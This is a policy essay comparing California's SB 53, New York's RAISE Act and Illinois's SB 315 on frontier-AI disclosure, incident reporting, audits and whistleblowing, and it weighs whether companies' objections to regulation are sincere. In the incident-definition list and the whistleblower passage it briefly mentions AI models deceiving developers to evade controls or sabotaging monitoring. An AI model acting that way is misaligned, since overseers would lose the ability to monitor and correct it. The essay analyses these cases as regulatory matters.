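The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure from developers above certain thresholds. These developers must publish what they do about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to officials, but their models don't need approval. Anthropic, which asked for large changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 a year later. The Daily Herald reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315.

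Disclosure appeals to legislators facing what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the evidence dilemma: precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and using the information disclosed to build the evidence for later regulation.

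### From a published plan to a better law

The process starts when a company publishes a safety framework. Writing one forces the company to decide in advance which test results would worry it and what it would do about them. This achieves little if the plan is weak. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how it defines dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company that did very little could say so and still comply. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

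The state then has to be able to punish companies that lie about their plans or ignore them, because otherwise the frameworks would serve only as publicity. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Vague promises are hard to enforce, though. Officials also cannot tell from a website whether a company ran the tests it promised, so they depend on employees or auditors to tell them.

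SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up with no revenue that trained such a model would break the law by hiding an incident, but would not face a fine under it.

Incident reports are supposed to give officials early warning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

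- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

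Only the last of these lets officials learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it leads to a death or injury, however dangerous the model is. According to the committee's analysis, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader. It counted any theft of weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any deception of this kind outside a test, even if it didn't increase the risk of catastrophe.

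Disclosure is also supposed to let customers, investors, journalists and rival companies compare developers and put pressure on the worst. The United States has done this successfully with pollution. In 1986 Congress required factories to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they released. Newspapers ranked the worst polluters, and reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade, though some of that fall may reflect changes in factories' accounting. Readers could compare factories because they all reported in pounds, but AI companies have no common unit. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and may redact trade secrets and security details.

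Finally, legislators are supposed to use the evidence to write better rules, but little of it will reach them in detail. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with developers' assessments of the risks of using models internally. The July 2025 draft would have made developers publish those assessments. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed report of a security flaw could help an attacker, but lawmakers cannot learn much about what went wrong from totals.

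The office that administers New York's RAISE Act can add reporting requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. The office's own yearly reports don't start until 2028.

### What the three laws require

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
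| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the other schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
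| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel | None in the Act | Stronger internal reporting duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is an audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found nothing like it in the other two laws. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

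An auditor with access to a company's records could discover that the company had skipped tests it promised, which nobody could learn from its website. A company that promised too few tests could still pass the audit. Companies also hire their own auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that weakened pollution audits in Gujarat.

A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required an audit every year from 2030. The Assembly committee proposed the delay to give enough auditors time to set up. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that the Legislature later deleted the requirement.

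California does more than New York to protect employees who raise concerns. A developer may not punish a protected employee for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who saw a model sabotage its monitoring would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and so might not cover the programmer's report. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial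 and specific danger to public safety.

In 2024, Anthropic asked for SB 1047's whistleblower rules to cover only direct employees who reported false statements or breaches of a safety plan, because it feared that broader rules would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets. SB 53 excludes contractors, as Anthropic wanted, but it also protects warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken.

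The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably cost it more than the fine.

All three laws let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of state requirements. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois also applies it to risk reduction and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These clauses partly address some companies' objection to filing the same report with several governments.

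### Fifteen days or 72 hours

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing from its experience of releasing models that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people handling an incident than to help. Legislators kept the 72 hours in SB 1047, but SB 53 adopted 15 days. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, counted from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

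Anthropic's argument is plausible for a full account of an incident, since early findings are often wrong, but weak for a first notice. On California's form, a developer gives only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and can amend the report later. Since 2018, European privacy law has required companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, but lets them supply the details in stages. A 15-day wait could also matter if another company was about to run the same kind of system and officials would pass the warning on.

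Anthropic supported both later laws with a 72-hour limit, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass them, as well as SB 53. If Anthropic had used the deadline as an excuse to avoid reporting, it would probably have opposed the later laws. Its support is consistent with a genuine but minor objection to the deadline.

Anthropic's concession was smaller than it seems, however, because the newer laws define incidents more narrowly. Under SB 1047, a theft of weights would have qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the newer laws, the 72-hour deadline will rarely apply. Anthropic's support for them therefore does not show that it would accept the same deadline for a broader range of incidents. In his June essay, Amodei asks for "prompt" reporting of safety incidents in four areas of risk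 but does not specify a number of hours.

California's 15-day limit will matter less from January 2027, when a developer whose model is available in New York will have to report a critical incident there within 72 hours. Such a developer will gain little by taking another 12 days to tell California.

### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, which may exceed or differ from what the law requires.

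Because Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, California can fine it for failing to follow the framework, but not simply for dropping a promise that appears only in the policy. The state can still fine the company for lying about either document. Anthropic argued that the law stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That is accurate, because a developer can weaken its framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

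SB 53 requires more of companies that used to publish their safety reports late. In July 2025, Musk's xAI released Grok 4, its leading model at the time, but did not publish a model card describing its safety tests until August. A large developer that did this now with a frontier model would break the law, because the report is due by the day of release.

Two studies from before SB 53 show how uneven voluntary disclosure had been. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping promises made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was just over 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study measures openness better than safety. The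 average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and the group of companies between those years, so the fall is only rough evidence that companies disclosed less. These figures give a baseline for judging SB 53.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, made an early accusation under the law. According to Fortune, it said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that this triggered a duty to protect against deceptive or uncooperative behaviour by the model. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended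 the duty to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

The episode shows that an outsider can compare a company's conduct with its published plan within days. It also shows why such a comparison may not lead to a penalty. OpenAI relied on an ambiguous sentence that it had written itself, SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the attorney general can sue for a fine.

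The public learned little from the law's incident reports in its first year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the first yearly summary, and in August 2026 it listed none as filed. Developers may have sent confidential reports that nobody outside the government has seen. Public information about the Hugging Face break-in, the Fable 5 jailbreak and the suspected foreign access to Mythos came from company statements and the press.

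SB 53 might not have required companies to report any of these incidents. The jailbreak did not involve stolen weights, injury or a model deceiving its developer. The break-in at Hugging Face would count only if it injured someone, amounted to a catastrophe, or involved OpenAI's models deceiving OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the models did deceive OpenAI, it could argue that this happened during a test, but that defence works only if the test was meant to provoke deception. Even a foreign group's access to Mythos would qualify only if it led to harm or to such deception.

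### Whether disclosure delays stronger rules

Critics suspect that companies support disclosure because it is cheap and makes stronger laws seem unnecessary. Anthropic (2025) gave this suspicion some support when it endorsed SB 53, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A company that already publishes a system card can use it as the report that SB 53 requires with each new model, so the extra cost is mostly legal work.

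New York offers the best evidence that a disclosure law can displace a stronger one. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the technology industry pressed for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on terms much closer to California's, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended version drops the ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

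But much of the industry did not accept disclosure as a compromise. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed SB 53 in July 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Illinois then took California's model and added audits, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a disclosure law can become the basis for a stricter one.

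Anthropic's reply to the criticism that disclosure demands little of companies is that it may come to demand more. It argues that as models become more powerful and competition grows, a company has more reason to cut its safety work or stop reporting on it, and that a law covering every large developer removes part of that temptation. The argument is sound for publication but weaker for the safety work itself, because SB 53 lets a company reduce that work as long as it rewrites its framework and explains why. In the same endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic asked for more detail about tests than the law requires and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. These requests demanded little of Anthropic, but a company that wanted no regulation beyond SB 53 would have had no reason to make them.

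In his June essay, Amodei defended disclosure as a way to gather evidence while the risks were still unclear, so that more precise laws could follow later. By June 2026 he thought it was time for those laws. At least for Anthropic, this change counts against the view that companies support disclosure only to avoid stronger rules.

The essay also supports the critics. Amodei called transparency and similar measures "not enough" but said they had "felt like all that was possible". Yet California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic had declined to ask Newsom to sign it. The evidence that changed Amodei's mind was chiefly Claude Mythos Preview, and none of it came from the reporting laws. When he wrote the essay, New York's law had not taken effect, Illinois's governor had not yet signed SB 315, and California had not published any summary of incidents.

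California's first summary may not supply much evidence for new laws. The definition of an incident is so narrow that the summary could list no incidents even in a year when AI models broke into another company's systems. Legislators could easily take that as proof that stronger rules are unnecessary.

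## Disagreement among researchers with no company to defend

A company that prefers disclosure to stronger rules may believe its own arguments, or it may just want the cheaper rule. If academics and nonprofit researchers with no stake in an AI developer reject a rule for the same reasons as the companies, then people can hold those reasons without a commercial motive. The reasons have to match, because two people can oppose the same bill on unrelated grounds. The researchers also have to be independent, and many of the best-known ones have ties to the industry.

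### The line-up over SB 1047

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They considered the bill the bare minimum of regulation, and noted that it did not require licensing or impose strict liability. LeCun opposed it, but he was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

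Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against the bill in Fortune the same month. She thought it would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and discourage them from publishing model weights, which universities need for research. Andrew Ng, who also teaches at Stanford, argued that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the general-purpose technology alone.

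| Researcher | Position on SB 1047 | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Worked at Google until 2023; early investor in the AI developer Cohere |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Co-founded Element AI, a start-up since sold; in 2025 founded a nonprofit, LawZero, whose donors include an early investor in Anthropic |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Runs the start-up World Labs, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill; early investor in Cohere |
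| Andrew Ng | Against | Runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups; joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, in 2024 |

Hinton and Li both invested in Cohere but took opposite sides, so the investment cannot explain both positions. Li's other ties do align with her argument.

Li's reasons also differ from Anthropic's. She objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. Anthropic accepted some of that responsibility but objected to state officials judging safety plans before any harm had occurred. Li's opposition is therefore some evidence about the objections of companies that publish their weights, such as Meta, but very little about Anthropic's. Ng's argument is closer to Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how people use a system.

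### Verification, licensing and a ban

After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked Li to help lead a working group on frontier models, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would publish their safety practices and outsiders could check them.

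The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out these recommendations. Its members proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the report, including a duty for developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models and the yearly audits that the Legislature later deleted. California therefore adopted more of the trust than the verification that the report recommended. Li had opposed one binding bill and then helped to design the basis for another, so she is unlikely to have opposed all regulation.

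Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing itself in 2023. They argued that it would not work for long, because training gets cheaper and people who ignore the law can eventually build what it restricts. They also thought that it would leave a few companies in control, and that if everyone depended on those companies' models, one flaw could do damage everywhere. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommended strengthening society's defences instead. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, but one of their main objections is that licensing would help large developers. Their argument supports Sacks's charge of regulatory capture but not his argument about the race with China.

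Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, shares the companies' dislike of detailed rules. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a January 2026 review of an essay by Amodei, he endorsed Amodei's preference for narrow intervention based on evidence, but warned that Anthropic's rising value might influence Amodei's views. Frazier wanted more restraint than Amodei in some respects. He asked legislators to give AI laws expiry dates, and he reported that start-ups doubt whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Five months later, Amodei moved further from Frazier's position by calling for mandatory testing.

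Other outsiders want licensing. A legal paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), proposes that developers make the case for a model's safety before they start building it. It argues that such a scheme could survive a free-speech challenge because the procedure would protect developers who felt wronged. The October 2026 article on Common Dreams would go further and bar AI developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. The licence conditions would include an independent evaluation, a public power to pause training regardless of any computing contract, and insurance proportional to the possible harm. The writer also wants managers and directors to be personally liable if they override safety findings.

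Some researchers think a licence would be too weak for the most powerful systems. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The next month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a treaty to pursue that aim. A ban would stop even a developer with an excellent safety record, which a licensing authority could approve. The companies' complaints about slow or incompetent examiners do not answer the case for a ban, because its supporters doubt that anyone can yet make such a system safe.

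### What surveys have asked

The opinions of a few famous people may be unrepresentative, and surveys can correct for that. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. In April and May 2023, 51 replied, and 98% of them agreed that the companies should have outsiders audit their models.

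The respondents included 25 AI company employees, 13 academics and 13 people from nonprofits and think tanks. The company employees generally agreed with the 50 statements more strongly than the others did, though not in every case.

| What AI companies should do | Company staff | Academics | Nonprofits and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
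| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify an appropriate state body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff were also less enthusiastic about pausing development after finding a dangerous capability (1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else). They seem to have welcomed scrutiny by other experts but been lukewarm about involving the state, much as several companies have been since. But none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to establish a difference or rule one out. The statements were also about good practice, and a person can think a practice is wise without wanting a law to require it.

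*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, from biological weapons to discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for limits set by a third party that would immediately halt development or release if crossed.

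Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people outside it. The ratings also depended on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Ball's main objection to approval is that competent regulators do not exist, so someone who fully agreed with him could still have given every measure the highest rating. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI laws.

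Interviews are better at showing reasons. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, seven of them at frontier companies and four who had left one. They asked about "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Opinion was split, and people in different jobs raised similar difficulties:

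- A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more precisely a limit is defined, for instance as a test score, the less it tracks the danger.
- A researcher at a frontier company thought it would be a nightmare to verify that everyone was complying.
- A researcher who had left a frontier company said that a limit set too early would block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.
- A scientist at another nonprofit preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to hard limits.

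The two nonprofit researchers had no developer to defend, and their doubts resemble those in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. The two groups' reasons match most closely here, though this rests on a few people. The paper's abstract reports that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures, but the paper identifies only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits.

In the largest survey, researchers in industry and academia gave similar answers to a question in which AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, questioned 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. They asked when companies should be allowed to train models on other people's text and images. Among researchers in industry, 43% said that companies should need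 the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. A company's policy can therefore differ sharply from what its researchers would choose, although many researchers in industry work for firms that train no large models.

Two-thirds of the same sample thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do once in use. This suggests support for liability, but the question did not distinguish strict liability from a reasonable-care standard, and it was about people rather than companies.

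Other surveys found little support for leaving the industry alone. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that experts and the American public both worried more about too little regulation than too much. In a European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a panel rated its agreement with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation through technical standards at 1.95 out of 5. The totals and averages for other questions imply a panel of about 18 people, so that score shows only the direction of opinion. None of these surveys included enough company staff and outsiders answering questions about the same licensing or liability law to compare their views.

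### Where the disagreement comes from

Estimates of the danger vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. Ng is at the other end, and once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

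Working for a company does not explain most of this variation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57, so the gap between safety researchers and other academics was more than five times the gap between academics and industry. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship.

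Researchers' answers also depend on what they are asked. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill in designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%. Yet only about 3% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both can be true because a person can see a real chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan's respondents also answered in 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in and the other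 incidents of 2026.

Researchers also disagree about whether the state can do its part. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% of the foreign-policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Opponents of licensing could cite this, but the question covered courts as well as regulators, so it is also evidence against relying on lawsuits. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, which is a reason for someone who fears irreversible harm to set up imperfect institutions now.

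Researchers at companies and universities disagree most clearly about how fast AI will progress. Most of the frontier-company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers' answers do not look like an excuse to avoid regulation, because predicting slow progress would serve that purpose better. However, sceptics among the participants pointed out that predicting fast progress helps a company raise money. Fast progress also supports both sides of the debate over regulation, since it leaves less time to wait for evidence but makes any fixed rule go out of date sooner. For the second reason, some interviewees wanted rules that could adapt.

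People who fear concentrated power disagree about whether governments should license AI companies. Saeri's experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and most of O'Donovan's researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over research. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not create a licence that only a few companies can obtain. The writer on Common Dreams concludes that governments must license those companies because only governments can restrain them, although he too warns that an administration could misuse the licence to extract favours.

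Bengio and the law professor Gabriel Weil both think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they favor different ways of regulating it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They also wanted developers to be liable for harms the developers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Weil would replace that standard with strict liability and add charges for near misses.

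They disagree mainly about who should decide whether a risk is worth taking. Under Bengio's approach, a public authority decides, so it needs expert staff and the power to refuse permission. Under Weil's, the developer decides and pays for its mistakes, so courts must be able to set damages for a catastrophe that has not happened. A government could do both, but a legislator who had time to pass only one would have to choose between trusting officials and trusting courts, and a better estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not settle that choice.

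### What the comparison cannot show

Independent support for an objection proves that someone can hold it sincerely, but not that a particular company does. Sincere researchers have objected to licensing, fixed tests, compute thresholds and liability for misuse, so a company's lobbyists can nearly always find a respectable argument against whichever rule would cost it most. The nonprofit researchers' doubts about red lines make Anthropic's 2024 argument more credible, but they do not show why Anthropic made it. Sincere objections can also be wrong, for example about what regulators can learn to do.

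Outside researchers' agreement with a company may not be independent evidence either. Anthropic's claim that its own safety framework proved ambiguous in practice comes from experience that few academics have, so a professor who repeats the claim is relying on Anthropic, even if he has no stake in the debate.

Funding and financial interests also complicate the comparison. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has paid for much of the nonprofit research on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. His philanthropy has also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett works. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up that sells AI safety tools when the centre's sister organisation was sponsoring SB 1047. Critics argued that the bill would bring the start-up customers, and he said he would give up his stake. A large Australian bank paid for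 Saeri's study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

None of these ties shows that anyone changed an opinion for money, and a donor may choose researchers who already agree with him. But the ties do make a person's job title a poor guide to independence. An opinion is more informative when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers, and he supported a bill that could have imposed costs on a company he had invested in. Ng's and Li's opposition was in line with their investments. It may be just as sincere, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a company that takes the same position is sincere.

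## How to tell a design critique from opposition to any rule

When an AI company writes to a legislator objecting to a bill, the legislator has to decide whether to amend it. If the company is criticising the design, fixing the fault should win its support. If it opposes every binding rule, it will accept the amendment, which usually weakens the bill, and then raise another objection. The legislator can seldom tell the two apart from the letter alone, and so has to look at what the company does before and after sending it.

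### Believed, correct, convenient

Arguments about a company's motives often mix up three questions: whether the company believes its objection, whether the objection is correct, and whether it is convenient for the company. All three answers can be yes. For example, a chief executive may sincerely fear that a licensing office would delay model releases, an office with no deadline may well cause such delays, and the company would lose sales every week it waited.

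Whether an objection is correct, whether the company benefits from it, and whether the company believes it are separate questions that need different evidence. Whether a rule would create a queue depends on deadlines and staffing, not on the company's motives. The company's accounts show how much a delay would cost it. Evidence of belief comes mostly from conduct and usually takes months or years to accumulate. People often mistakenly conclude that a convenient objection must be insincere, or that an insincere one must be wrong. An opponent of all regulation could still be right that the questions in a fixed test will leak into training data, and legislators who ignored the warning because of who gave it would write a bad test.

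Whether a company believes its own objection matters more when the objection rests on information that only the company has, such as Anthropic's report that its safety framework had proved ambiguous in practice. The value of such a report depends on whether the company is being candid.

A single objection does little to distinguish a critic of a rule's design from an opponent of any rule, because both would make it. Opponents also rarely say that they oppose all rules. The main American business lobby wrote in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that government had "an important and appropriate role" in regulating AI, then asked Newsom to veto the bill as "premature". Anthropic had also argued a month earlier that it was too soon for prescriptive standards, but it attached a list of the sections it wanted California to delete or rewrite.

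### Six tests of a company's conduct

Six questions help to separate the two kinds of company:

- Does it propose a binding alternative in legislative language?
- Does it back the bill once the drafters have met its points?
- Does it state a reversal condition and honour it?
- Does it raise the same objection when its rivals would bear the cost?
- Does the rule it prefers cost it anything?
- Do its lobbying and spending match its letters?

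Each test can give a false pass to an opponent of all rules or a false fail to a genuine critic.

Asking whether a company has proposed legislative language is a useful test because such language is hard to keep vague. A company can support "sensible safeguards" without committing itself to anything, but anyone can compare a proposed clause with the one it would replace. The comparison has to be with the law that would otherwise apply. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have put binding duties on developers, but it would also have displaced some state rules and narrowed federal powers. An opponent of regulation could propose a similar bill to get rid of stricter laws and still pass the test. The test is also likely to wrongly fail a small developer with no lawyers to draft a bill, or a company content to endorse someone else's text. Proposing a bill also gives critics more to attack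 than offering only principles would. According to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026), Anthropic was on the defensive after its draft leaked.

Support for an amended bill is better evidence that a company objected to the design, because the company has to stop fighting the bill. It is weak evidence if the amendments removed the bill's substance, or if the bill was going to become law anyway. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, according to NDTV. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The endorsement can hardly have affected those two. This test can also make a company look opposed to any rule when legislators accepted only some of its points. California made only some of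 the changes that Anthropic had set as its condition for supporting SB 1047, so Amodei's lukewarm letter to Newsom in August 2024 broke no promise.

A critic's stated condition for supporting regulation is most useful when an outsider can tell whether it has been met. A company that promises to accept standards "once the science is settled" can keep that promise forever by doing nothing, and so be mistaken for a design critic. A critic can also fail the test by supporting regulation before the condition is met. In 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing because the danger had become clear, which was not the condition he had set in 2024. A strict assessor would conclude that he had ignored his own condition, even though he had moved toward regulation.

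One check is whether a company raises the same objection when a rule would bind only its rivals. Suppose it argues that nobody yet knows how to test a model for biological dangers. That objection applies equally to a bill that would require such tests only of developers that publish their weights. If the company keeps its own weights private and supports that bill, the state of the science was probably not its main concern. But it might reasonably answer that published weights cannot be recalled, so even a poor test is worth running on them. In that case, the check would wrongly count against the company. The check can also wrongly clear a company that defends its rivals only because it expects the rule to reach it next.

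The cost to a company of the rule it prefers has to be compared with the cost to its competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. The larger company might therefore gain from the rule while paying for it, as Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes. A low cost can also wrongly count against a company that pays almost nothing because it already does what the rule requires, since by supporting the rule it gives up the freedom to stop.

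Lobbying and spending are informative because companies do not intend them as public statements. By the spring of 2026, political committees funded by the AI industry were putting millions of dollars into state races, according to Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Money can also go through a trade association or come from an executive's or investor's own pocket, so it does not appear in the company's record. Federal lobbying reports can lead readers to mistake support for opposition, because they list the bills that lobbyists worked on and the total spent, but not which side the lobbyists took.

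### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much uncertain evidence should change one's mind. In an imaginary group of 1,000 companies that criticize particular designs and 1,000 that oppose any binding rule, a company picked at random is equally likely to be either. The following figures are invented because nobody has a sample of companies whose true motives are known.

Suppose a legislature proposes licensing to 1,000 critics, companies that would accept a well-designed rule, and 1,000 opponents of any rule. If a critic objects with probability 0.6 and an opponent with probability 0.95, then about 600 critics and 950 opponents object. The chance that an objecting company is a critic is 600 out of 1,550, or about 39%, which is not much lower than the 50% chance before it objected.

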